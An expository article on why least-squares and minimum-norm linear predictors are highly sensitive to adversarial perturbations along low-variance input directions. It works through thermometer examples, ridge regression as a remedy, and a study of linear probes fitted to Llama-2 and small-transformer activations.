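# Adversarial sensitivity of least-squares and minimum-norm linear predictors along low-variance directions

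## Covariance directions, linear fits and worst-case error

A linear predictor estimates a number by multiplying each number in its input by a fixed weight and adding the products. Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the average squared error on past examples. A predictor fitted this way can be accurate on ordinary inputs but give a very different answer when someone moves an input a short distance in a well-chosen direction. A small change chosen to do harm is called an adversarial perturbation, and the person who chooses it is the adversary. Most work on such perturbations concerns neural networks, where changes to an image too faint for people to notice can make a classifier misclassify the object.

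Linear predictors are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs, in a way that can be worked out by hand. Much of this vulnerability comes from directions in which the data hardly vary. Noise in the training data can inflate the weights in those directions, or training can leave them at their initial values, with almost no effect on ordinary test error. An adversary can exploit these weights by choosing inputs unlike the data.

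### Principal directions

Let an input $x$ be a vector of $d$ numbers with mean zero, and let its target be

$$y = x^\top w^* + \text{noise}.$$

The true weights are $w^*$, and the noise is independent of $x$, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A training set has $n$ pairs of an input $x$ and its response, and $\gamma = d/n$ is the dimension ratio. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues analyse linear fits under this model in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019).

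The eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$ of the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ are orthogonal unit vectors called the principal directions, and the components of the inputs along them are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue $s_i$ is the variance of the inputs along $v_i$, with $s_1 \ge \dots \ge s_d$. A low-variance direction is one whose eigenvalue is zero or small relative to the largest ones. A weight vector $w$ has coefficient $w_i = v_i^\top w$ along $v_i$, which generally differs from its weight on the $i$-th raw input. By Pythagoras' theorem, $\lVert w\rVert^2 = \sum_i w_i^2$.

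Two thermometers in the same room make a small example. Take each reading as a deviation from its mean, scaled to variance 1, and suppose that the two have correlation 0.99:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first principal direction, $v_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, along which both readings rise together, has variance 1.99. The second, $v_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, along which one reading rises while the other falls, has variance of only 0.01. The readings move together because the room's temperature changes, and they differ mainly because the instruments are imperfect.

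Photographs have a similar structure on a much larger scale. Most of the variation in natural images lies in coarse patterns, and very little in fine ones (high frequencies). Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, removed more than half of the frequency components from training images, either the weakest or the highest-frequency ones. Neural networks trained on what remained still classified the original test images well. Frequencies are only a proxy for principal directions, but the experiment suggests that real data contain many directions a predictor can do without.

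### Fitting the weights

The training inputs form the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$, and the targets form a vector $y$. Least squares finds a weight vector $w$ that minimizes the mean squared error $\frac1n\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2$. If the columns of $X$ are linearly independent, which requires $d \le n$, the solution is unique and equals $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the length of the weight vector:

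$$\hat w_\lambda = \arg\min_w \left\{ \tfrac1n \lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2 \right\} = (X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the regularization strength. Some texts add the penalty to the sum of squared errors instead of the mean, so their $\lambda$ is $n$ times this one. Along an eigenvector of the sample covariance $X^\top X/n$ with sample variance $\hat s$, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient by $\hat s/(\hat s + \lambda)$. The penalty has the same form in all directions, but it shrinks the coefficient by a larger fraction where the data vary less. If the thermometers' sample covariance equaled $\Sigma$, then $\lambda = 0.1$ would keep 95 percent of the coefficient along $v_1$ and 9 percent of the one along $v_2$.

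When $d$ exceeds $n$, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit every training target exactly, noise included. Such an exact fit is interpolation. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of these vectors:

$$\hat w_0 = \arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad Xw = y.$$

The minimum-norm interpolator is the limit of ridge regression as $\lambda$ goes to 0, so it is also called the "ridgeless" estimator. Gradient descent on the squared error also converges to it if it starts from zero weights and takes small enough steps. As Hastie and colleagues explain, every step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs, which contains only one interpolator. Starting from other weights can lead to a different solution.

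### The worst-case error of a linear predictor

Suppose that a predictor $w$ meets an input $x$ with target $y$, and write $e = y - w^\top x$ for the residual, the error without any attack. The adversary replaces $x$ by $x + \delta$, where the length of $\delta$ is at most the attack budget $\varepsilon$, and the target stays at $y$. The error becomes $e - w^\top\delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality $|w^\top\delta|$ is at most $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$, and it reaches that value when $\delta$ points along $w$ or directly against it. One of these two choices pushes the error further from zero, so

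$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big(y - w^\top(x+\delta)\big)^2 = \big(|e| + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert\big)^2.$$

The worst perturbation is $\delta = -\operatorname{sign}(e)\,\varepsilon\, w/\lVert w\rVert$. It is the same for every input except for its sign, so an adversary who knows the weights does not need to search for it.

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove this as their Lemma 1, and for a wider family of attacks. If some other norm measures the size of $\delta$, then the dual norm replaces the Euclidean length of $w$:

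$$\lVert w\rVert_* = \max\{w^\top u : \lVert u\rVert \le 1\}.$$

The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the adversary may instead change every raw input by up to $\varepsilon$, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst attack shifts each input by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, give the same formula averaged over training examples, as an objective for fitting. The choice of norm and the scale of the inputs matter a good deal once $d$ is large. Attacks are Euclidean unless another norm is named.

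Averaging over fresh inputs turns the formula into a statement about risk. Let $R(w) = \mathbb{E}[e^2]$ be the standard risk and $R_\varepsilon(w)$ the worst-case risk. Expanding the square gives

$$R_\varepsilon(w) = R(w) + \varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert^2 + 2\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert\,\mathbb{E}|e|.$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the first two are a lower bound. The average absolute residual cannot exceed the root of the average squared one, so $\big(\sqrt{R(w)} + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert\big)^2$ is an upper bound. And since $(a+b)^2 \le 2(a^2+b^2)$ for any two numbers,

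$$R(w) + \varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert^2 \;\le\; R_\varepsilon(w) \;\le\; 2\big(R(w) + \varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert^2\big).$$

These bounds, from equation 8 of Ribeiro and Schön and the step that follows it, hold for any input distribution with finite averages. They bound the adversarial risk in terms of the standard risk and the length of the weight vector. They also help explain why ridge regression is a natural defence, since its objective has the same two parts, with $\lambda$ in place of $\varepsilon^2$ and training error in place of risk.

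For Gaussian inputs and noise, the average absolute residual is exactly $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{R(w)}$, or about 0.80 times the square root of the risk. The worst-case risk then has a closed form, which Scetbon and Dohmatob state for any attack norm in *Robust Linear Regression* (2023). This risk is at most 1.80 times the sum of the two parts, and it is closest to that multiple when the parts are equal. Constants differ between works because some, including Ma and colleagues and *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026), define the loss as half the squared error.

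### The two parts, direction by direction

The standard risk splits into label noise, which no predictor can remove, and the excess standard risk, which comes from wrong weights. To separate them, write the residual as $e = \text{noise} + x^\top(w^* - w)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero because the noise is independent of the input, which leaves

$$R(w) = \sigma^2 + (w-w^*)^\top\Sigma\,(w-w^*) = \sigma^2 + \sum_i s_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2.$$

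The attack term has no eigenvalues in it:

$$\varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert^2 = \varepsilon^2\sum_i w_i^2.$$

The standard risk thus weights an error in the coefficient along $v_i$ by $s_i$, which may be close to zero. In the attack term, however, all coefficients have equal weight, regardless of the variance along their directions.

In the thermometer example, let the quantity to predict be the average of the two readings plus some noise, so the true weights are $(0.5, 0.5)$. A fit on a small, noisy sample might instead produce the weights $(2.5, -1.5)$. On most days the two predictors give nearly the same answer, because the readings are nearly equal and both sets of weights add to 1. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the contributions are as follows.

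| | Along $v_1$ (together) | Along $v_2$ (apart) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance $s_i$ | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| True coefficient | 0.71 | 0 |
| Fitted coefficient | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| Contribution to excess standard risk | 0 | 0.08 |
| Contribution to attack term | 0.125 | 2.0 |

The bad fit adds 0.08 to the standard risk. If the noise variance is 1, the risk rises from 1.00 to 1.08, a difference that could easily go undetected with a modest test set. The adversary can shift the prediction of the true weights by 0.35 and that of the fitted weights by 1.46, which is more than the standard deviation of the quantity to be predicted. Excluding label noise and assuming Gaussian inputs, the worst-case risk is 0.125 for the true weights and about 2.86 for the fitted weights. An equally large error along $v_1$ would have added 15.9 to the standard risk, and the fit would have been rejected.

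An unneeded coefficient $w_i$ adds $s_i w_i^2$ to the standard risk and $\varepsilon^2 w_i^2$ to the attack term. A variance can therefore be called low when the standard deviation $\sqrt{s_i}$ is smaller than the budget $\varepsilon$, because the attack term then dominates. Along $v_2$ the standard deviation is 0.1, so a budget of 0.5 moves an input five standard deviations, to where ordinary data practically never fall. Along $v_1$ the same budget covers about a third of a standard deviation.

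Neural networks show some signs of a similar pattern. Ma and colleagues trained image classifiers with three common optimization methods and added random noise to the test images, one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy about equally for all the networks. Noise in the higher bands reduced accuracy much more for some networks than for others, although their accuracy on clean images was similar. Because the noise was random rather than adversarial and the networks are not linear, the link with the formulas above is a suggestive analogy.

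### Directions without variance and directions without data

If $s_i = 0$, no input has a component along $v_i$, so the coefficient along $v_i$ does not affect the standard risk, and no amount of training data gives information about it. Ma and colleagues build their linear analysis on this case. Their targets are noiseless and some frequencies have zero variance, so all weight vectors that are correct on the remaining frequencies have zero standard risk and the same ordinary test error. The worst-case risk of such a vector $w$ is $\varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ when the squared error is not halved. This risk is smallest when $w$ has zero weight on every zero-variance frequency.

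A training sample can also miss directions in which fresh inputs vary a great deal. The $n$ training inputs span at most $n$ dimensions, so when $d > n$ the sample misses at least $d - n$ dimensions, for any $\Sigma$. With 100 uncorrelated features of variance 1 and 50 training examples, the sample misses at least 50 dimensions, each with variance 1 in the population. In the training data, these dimensions look the same as directions of zero variance, but errors along them enter the standard risk at full weight because fresh inputs vary there.

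The minimum-norm interpolator puts no weight on any uncovered direction. This is ideal if the population variance along that direction is zero, but otherwise the predictor ignores part of the input that may matter, and its accuracy falls. If the 100 training inputs are Gaussian, they span a random subspace that contains, on average, a share $n/d$ of the squared length of $w^*$, here one half. The rest adds to the standard risk. The adversary gains nothing by moving an input along uncovered directions, since the prediction does not change.

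The directions that the training inputs do not span seldom coincide with principal directions, so a minimum-norm fit can still have large coefficients along low-variance principal directions, especially when the targets are noisy. If training starts from nonzero weights, unpenalized gradient descent does not change the components of those weights orthogonal to the training inputs. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) contains the corresponding result for a small neural network trained without regularization on data that lie in a subspace, where the components of the first-layer weights perpendicular to that subspace do not change.

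### Consistent perturbations and unavoidable sensitivity

The worst-case formula holds the target fixed while the input changes. This is reasonable for a photograph of a panda with a little added noise, because the photograph still shows a panda. It is less clearly reasonable for the thermometers. If both readings rise by half a degree because the room has warmed, the quantity to predict has also risen, so the prediction should rise too. The formula still counts that change as error. Even the true weights $w^*$ have a worst-case risk of $\varepsilon^2\lVert w^*\rVert^2$ on top of the noise-related terms, and this extra risk is the source of the earlier figure of 0.125.

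One remedy is to allow the adversary only consistent perturbations, those that leave the true target unchanged. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses such perturbations in an analysis of noiseless linear regression. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, define them for linear targets by the condition $\delta^\top w^* = 0$. The derivation of the worst-case error goes through as before, except that $w_\perp$, the part of $w$ at right angles to $w^*$, takes the place of $w$:

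$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon,\;\delta^\top w^*=0}\big(y - w^\top(x+\delta)\big)^2 = \big(|e| + \varepsilon\lVert w_\perp\rVert\big)^2.$$

Under this rule, the true weights are immune to attack. The attack term for the bad thermometer fit drops only from 2.125 to 2.0, because the fit's surplus coefficient is orthogonal to the true weights.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, carry the idea over to predictors that report only a sign, "above" or "below". For Gaussian inputs, the probability that a consistent perturbation within the budget can flip the reported sign is

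$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\lVert w_\perp\rVert}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The numerator depends only on length, while the denominator weights each squared coefficient by $s_i$. Of two predictors with the same $\lVert w_\perp\rVert$ and equally well aligned with the truth, the one whose surplus weight lies in low-variance directions is therefore easier to fool, and Vilucchio and colleagues confirm this in simulations with rapidly decaying eigenvalues. For the bad thermometer fit the probability is about 83 percent. For the true weights it is zero.

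With unrestricted perturbations some sensitivity is the price of being accurate at all. The only linear predictor that an adversary cannot move is $w = 0$, and its excess standard risk is $\sum_i s_i (w_i^*)^2$, the entire variance of the true signal. Scetbon and Dohmatob work out when the true weights are still the best choice under Euclidean attack, again for Gaussian inputs and with label noise left out. They are, as long as

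$$\varepsilon \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\lVert w^*\rVert}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i^*)^2/s_i}}.$$

The sum in the denominator is large when the target depends on low-variance directions. For the average of the two thermometers, which depends on $v_1$ alone, the limit is 1.13, so at a budget of 0.5 no linear predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the true weights. If the target were the difference between the readings, the limit would be 0.08, and at the same budget the true weights would have 25 times the worst-case risk of a predictor that ignores its inputs. That sensitivity would come from the target, so no fitting rule could remove it without giving up accuracy.

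Results about vulnerable fits therefore need to separate the fit's sensitivity from the target's own. Donhauser and colleagues restrict the adversary to consistent perturbations. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, do not impose this restriction but assume that $\lVert w^*\rVert$ is finite. They object that several earlier accounts of a conflict between accuracy and robustness used targets that were not robust themselves, so a sensitive predictor was to be expected. If $\lVert w^*\rVert$ stays bounded while the norm of the fitted weights grows without limit, the growth must come from the fit.

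## Ordinary least squares with more data than inputs: a probe on a language model

The bad thermometer fit had a coefficient of 2.83 along a direction where the true coefficient was zero. Label noise alone can produce an error of that size. The typical size of such an error is easiest to calculate when the training set has more examples than inputs ($n > d$), because least squares then usually has a single solution.

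### One coefficient at a time

Let $v_i$ be the principal directions of the training sample, that is, the eigenvectors of $X^\top X/n$, and let $\hat s_i$ be the sample variance along $v_i$. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, these are usually close to their population counterparts. Write $z_{ij} = v_i^\top x_j$ for the coordinate of the $j$-th training input along $v_i$. The ridge objective is then

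$$\frac1n\sum_j\Big(y_j - \sum_i w_i z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i w_i^2 .$$

Expanding the square gives products of coordinates along different directions. Those products average to zero over the sample, because coordinates along different sample principal directions are uncorrelated. What remains is a constant plus one separate quadratic for each coefficient:

$$(\hat s_i + \lambda)\,w_i^2 - 2c_i w_i, \qquad c_i = \frac1n\sum_j z_{ij}\,y_j .$$

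Here $c_i$ is the sample covariance between the target and the coordinate along $v_i$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat w_i = \frac{c_i}{\hat s_i + \lambda},$$

and $\lambda = 0$ gives least squares. Each coefficient depends only on the covariance with the target and the variance along its own direction.

To find the effect of label noise, replace $y_j$ by the true signal plus noise. The covariance becomes $c_i = \hat s_i w_i^* + u_i$, where $u_i$ is the average of $z_{ij}$ times the noise on example $j$. This average has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2\hat s_i/n$. Hence

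$$\hat w_i = \frac{\hat s_i}{\hat s_i+\lambda}\,w_i^* + \frac{u_i}{\hat s_i+\lambda}.$$

Under least squares the first term is the true coefficient, and the second has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\hat s_i}.$$

As the variance falls, the accidental covariance $u_i$ shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{\hat s_i}$, but least squares divides it by $\hat s_i$, so the resulting error grows as $1/\sqrt{\hat s_i}$. Similarly, a line fitted through points bunched in a narrow range of $x$ can tilt steeply and still pass close to all of them. In the thermometer example, with noise variance 1 and a variance of 0.01 along $v_2$, a sample of about a dozen days gives a typical error of 2.83.

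Ridge regression multiplies both terms by the shrinkage factor $\hat s_i/(\hat s_i+\lambda)$. Hastie (2020) shows in *Ridge Regularization* that this biases the average coefficient toward zero by a fraction $\lambda/(\hat s_i+\lambda)$ and reduces the noise variance to $\sigma^2\hat s_i/\big(n(\hat s_i+\lambda)^2\big)$. This variance is largest where $\hat s_i = \lambda$, so the standard deviation of a ridge coefficient never exceeds $\sigma/(2\sqrt{n\lambda})$, however little the inputs vary, whereas that of a least-squares coefficient has no upper bound.

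Hastie also describes a way to get nearly the same fit without a penalty. The method makes many copies of each training input, adds independent random noise of variance $\lambda$ in every direction, keeps the original targets, and runs least squares on the result. The noise adds variance in directions where the inputs varied little, so a large coefficient along those directions now causes noticeable training errors.

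### The price of a noisy coefficient

An error in the coefficient along $v_i$ enters the standard risk with weight $s_i$. If the sample and population variances agree, the noise along each direction therefore adds

$$s_i\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n s_i} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

to the standard risk, whatever the variance. To the attack term $\varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert^2$, the same noise adds $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(n s_i)$, which has no upper limit as $s_i$ falls.

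Suppose we have $n = 100$ examples with noise variance 1, and two directions with variances 1 and 0.0001. The true coefficients along them are 1 and 0, and the attack budget is $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| | Along $v_1$ | Along $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance $s_i$ | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Least squares: standard deviation of the coefficient | 0.1 | 10 |
| Least squares: noise added to standard risk | 0.01 | 0.01 |
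| Least squares: noise added to attack term | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.01$: share of the coefficient kept | 99% | 1% |
| Ridge: standard deviation of the coefficient | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ridge: noise added to attack term | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The standard risk is about 1.02 for the least-squares fit and about 1.01 for the ridge fit, a difference too small to detect on most test sets. But the adversary can move the least-squares prediction by about 0.8 on average, and the ridge prediction by only 0.1. Nearly all of that 0.1 comes from the true coefficient along $v_1$, which the penalty shrinks by 1 percent. More data would also solve the problem for least squares, but it takes a million examples to reduce the standard deviation along $v_2$ from 10 to 0.1.

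Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, gave the classical account of this inflation and of the penalty as a remedy. They showed that the average squared distance between the fitted and the true weights is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i 1/\hat s_i$ in the notation used here, and that the fitted vector is too long by the same amount:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat w\rVert^2 = \lVert w^*\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i\frac{1}{\hat s_i}.$$

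Multiplied by $\varepsilon^2$, this is the average attack term of a least-squares fit. Hoerl and Kennard had in mind an engineer, not an adversary. The engineer fits an equation to records of a process, uses it to control or optimize that process, and may change one input alone even though several always moved together in the records. Hoerl and Kennard wrote that anyone who hands over such an equation must warn the user "not to take partial derivatives (a useless caution in practice)". The partial derivatives of a linear predictor are its weights, so an adversary who knows the weights can work out the best attack.

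They also proved that some positive penalty always brings the weights closer to the truth on average than least squares does. Any positive $\lambda$ below $\sigma^2/(n\max_i (w_i^*)^2)$ is enough. This guarantee is about error in the weights, and the penalty strength that works best under attack is a different quantity.

These formulas treat the training inputs as fixed. When $d$ is a sizeable fraction of $n$, the smallest sample variances tend to be below the population values, which makes the inflation worse. For Gaussian inputs, averaging over training sets replaces $n$ with $n-d-1$ in the noise variance, so the variance of the coefficient along a population direction is $\sigma^2/\big((n-d-1)s_i\big)$. This correction is slight with 100 examples and two inputs, but it doubles the variance with 8,000 examples and 4,096 inputs.

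### Reading birth years from Llama 2

Those last figures come from a linear predictor that researchers fitted inside a language model. As the model processes text, each layer holds a vector of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. A linear probe is a linear predictor that estimates some quantity of interest from one of these vectors. Researchers use probes to find out what information the activations contain. Many also edit the activations along the probe's weight vector, hoping to change the model's output in a predictable way.

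Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, asked whether the fitting rule affects that second use. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "*name* was born in 19", where each name belonged to someone born between 1900 and 1999. The probe's input was the 4,096-dimensional layer 8 activation vector at the name's last token, and its target was the person's true birth year, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

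There was already good evidence that a usable direction exists for this kind of data. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) edited the activations of a larger Llama 2 model along directions that predict birth year. As the edit grew, the model's answer for the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year moved from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968. If editing along a probe's direction doesn't change the output in this setting, the problem is probably with the probe.

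The test uses pairs of people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s, each named in a separate prompt. Emneby and colleagues take the 1920s activation vector and replace its component along the probe's direction with the component from the 1980s vector. They change nothing else and run the rest of the network. They then compute an expected decade between 0 and 9 from the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between this expected decade and the decade of the person whose component they copied in. Without the edit, the loss is 13.7.

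As a reference, they used Distributed Alignment Search, which finds a direction by gradient descent directly on the intervention loss, without using the probe's objective. They fitted ridge probes over a wide range of penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss.

| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along it | Angle to trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
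| Ridge, $\lambda = 10^4$ | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

Least squares has by far the lowest probe loss, which is the mean squared error on the birth year. But swapping components along its direction has no effect on the intervention loss. Swapping along the ridge direction roughly halves the intervention loss, even though interventions were used only to choose $\lambda$. None of the three directions gives full control of the output.

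The penalty of $10^4$ looks large because Emneby and colleagues add it to the sum of squared errors. Dividing it by 8,000 to match the convention used here gives 1.25. With this penalty, a direction with variance 1.25 keeps half its coefficient, and one with variance 0.01 keeps less than 1 percent. The penalty has practically no effect along the top principal direction, where the variance is 25,570.

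They attribute the least-squares failure to the noise described in the calculation above. Most directions in the activation space presumably have nothing to do with birth year, but in a finite sample each has some accidental covariance with it, and least squares turns this into large coefficients wherever the variance is low. To test this, they took the principal directions from one half of the prompts and measured the covariances on the other half. Of the 4,096 directions, 3,976 had a covariance within three standard errors of zero. Noise alone would put about 11 directions outside that range, but 120 were outside it, so a small minority of directions are genuinely related to birth year.

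Many directions that are useless individually might still be useful in combination, so Emneby and colleagues searched the span of the 100 directions with the largest least-squares weights. These directions account for 34.8 percent of the weight vector's squared length. They found no direction in that span that moves the output appreciably. The search did not test the rest, almost two thirds of the squared length, which is spread over thousands of directions with small weights.

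### Held-out error of the birth-year probes

The probe losses in the table are training errors, which make least squares look more accurate than it is on new prompts. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on 80 percent of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the least-squares loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

Classical theory accounts for the jump well. For Gaussian inputs, the average training error of least squares is $\sigma^2(1-d/n)$, and its average error on fresh inputs is $\sigma^2(n-1)/(n-d-1)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the part of the target's variance that no linear predictor could explain from these activations. Setting $\sigma^2 = 0.1375$ reproduces the training loss of 0.067 with all 8,000 prompts. For a fit to 6,400 of them, the same value gives losses of 0.05 in training and 0.38 on fresh prompts, which match the measured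 losses. This is a calculation from the published figures, and real activations are not Gaussian, but the agreement suggests that the least-squares probe behaves like an ordinary noisy regression.

For a fit to all 8,000 prompts, the formula predicts an error of about 0.28 on new prompts, and the ridge probe's measured error is also 0.28. With this much data, ordinary test error would hardly distinguish the two probes, even though their directions have very different effects on the network.

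### How far an activation must move

Emneby and colleagues tested interventions on the network but did not attack the probes. The worst-case formula from the introduction requires the length of each weight vector, which the paper does not report, but readers can calculate it from the losses and variances in the table.

The variance of a probe's readout equals $\lVert w\rVert^2$ times the variance of the activations along its direction. For least squares, the training error and the variance of the readout add up to the variance of the target, which is 1. The readout therefore has variance $1 - 0.0671 = 0.933$, and

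$$\lVert w\rVert = \sqrt{\frac{0.933}{0.0210}} \approx 6.7 .$$

For ridge regression the decomposition has an extra term, because the penalty keeps the readout from following the target fully. With the penalty on the mean scale, the fitted weights satisfy $(X^\top X/n + \lambda I)w = X^\top y/n$, and substituting this into the squared error gives

$$\text{training error} = 1 - \lVert w\rVert^2\,(\text{variance along } w + 2\lambda).$$

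With $\lambda = 1.25$ this becomes $0.251 = 1 - 6.33\,\lVert w\rVert^2$, so $\lVert w\rVert \approx 0.34$.

An activation shift of length $\delta$ along $w$ moves the readout by $\delta\lVert w\rVert$. Moving the readout by one standard deviation of the target takes a shift of $1/6.7 \approx 0.15$ for the least-squares probe and $1/0.34 \approx 2.9$ for the ridge probe. One standard deviation would be about 29 years if the birth years were spread evenly over the century. The activations have a standard deviation of 160 along the top principal direction, so a shift of 0.15 is about a thousandth of the ordinary variation there.

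We can compute the worst-case risk by assuming that both probes have an error of 0.28 on fresh prompts and that the residuals are Gaussian. At a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the ridge probe's risk rises from 0.28 to about 0.33. The least-squares probe's risk rises to about 2.1, more than twice the error of always guessing the average year. These figures assume that the adversary can edit the activations directly. An adversary who controls only the prompt's text can reach far fewer activation vectors, and might find no prompt that produces the worst shift.

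The interchange experiment is still close to such an attack. Replacing the component along $w$ changes the probe's readout to exactly the readout for the other person. For the least-squares probe, this takes an edit of typical length 0.2, calculated for randomly paired prompts from the variance along the probe's direction. The edit leaves the network's own estimate of the decade about as far from its estimate for the other person as before. For the ridge probe, the typical edit has length 2.8 and also moves the network's estimate, so part of the change in the readout corresponds to a real change in what the probe is meant to measure.

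### A small transformer without sampling noise

The second testbed of Emneby and colleagues has no sampling noise. It uses a small network from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), trained on sequences of three symbols from a hidden Markov model. The Markov model moves at random between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best prediction of the next symbol depends on the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the network's 64 activations to the belief state and recovered the fractal pattern of belief states almost perfectly, even when they fitted on 20 percent of the data and tested on the rest.

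Emneby and colleagues took every sequence of one to eight symbols, weighted each by its probability, and fitted probes to the exact belief states. They then chose a target change in the belief state and made the smallest edit to the activations that changes the probe's readout by that amount. An adversary attacking the probe would choose the same edit under the geometry of the worst-case formula. The intervention loss measures how far the network's next-symbol probabilities after the edit are from those implied by the target belief state.

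| Directions | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along them | Angle to trained directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |

The pattern is the same as in Llama but more extreme. Edits along the least-squares directions have almost no effect on the network's output, and a single direction with variance $10^{-18}$ accounts for 91.5 percent of the squared weight. Edits along the ridge directions mostly steer the output as intended.

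The noise variance $\sigma^2/(n\hat s_i)$ cannot explain this result, since the data are exhaustive. The formula $c_i/\hat s_i$ still applies, and dividing by a small $\hat s_i$ inflates any covariance along a low-variance direction, whatever its origin. Emneby and colleagues do not determine where that covariance comes from.

Held-out testing also fails to reveal that the least-squares probe's directions are inert on the hidden Markov data. On a held-out part of the sequences, that probe had a loss of 0.00043, while the ridge probe's loss was 0.0049, more than ten times as high. In Llama, the held-out loss did show that the least-squares fit to 6,400 prompts was poor.

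### Signal in low-variance directions

Ridge regression helps in these examples because the low-variance directions contain little information about the target, which need not hold in general. If the true coefficient along $v_2$ in the numerical example were 100 instead of 0, that direction would account for as much of the target's variance as $v_1$ does. Ridge with $\lambda = 0.01$ would keep 1 percent of the coefficient and add about 0.98 to the standard risk.

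Hoerl and Kennard worked out the ideal penalty for each direction when the penalties can differ. In the present notation it is $\sigma^2/\big(n(w_i^*)^2\big)$, which does not depend on the input variance along the direction. If the true coefficient along $v_2$ is 100, the ideal penalty is one millionth and the fit keeps 99 percent of the coefficient, whereas a true coefficient of zero makes the ideal penalty infinite. Using a single $\lambda$ for all directions amounts to guessing that the true coefficients are similar in size, since in practice nobody knows them beforehand.

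Statisticians have found many cases where low-variance directions matter. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) collects four of them to counter the growing habit of discarding such directions without examining them. In one, the target is the height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport, which depends on humidity. The difference between the air temperature and the dew point measures humidity. These two temperatures rise and fall together, so their difference accounted for only 0.4 percent of the variation in the weather data, yet it was easily the best predictor. The resulting sensitivity comes from the target and not from the fit, as it does when the target equals the difference between the two thermometers. In a chemical engineering example, a useful component accounted for 0.06 percent of the variation.

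In a related case from brain imaging, an input gets a large weight even though it carries no signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, consider two sensors. One records a brain signal plus a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance. The best decoder subtracts the second reading from the first, giving both equally large weights. If the disturbance has 100 times the variance of the signal, the subtraction direction has only about 0.25 percent of the total variance. More data will not shrink the weight on the signal-free sensor, because that weight cancels the disturbance.

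Neural networks can also perform important computations in directions with little variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that classifies inputs by two features, one simple and one complicated, and makes no errors on held-out data for either. The simple feature explains more than half of the variance in the network's last hidden layer, and the complicated one about 5 percent. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), a single-author company paper, reports a cruder test on the language model GPT-2. Keeping only the eight activation directions that together hold about 95 percent of the variance raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 47 to 3,441.

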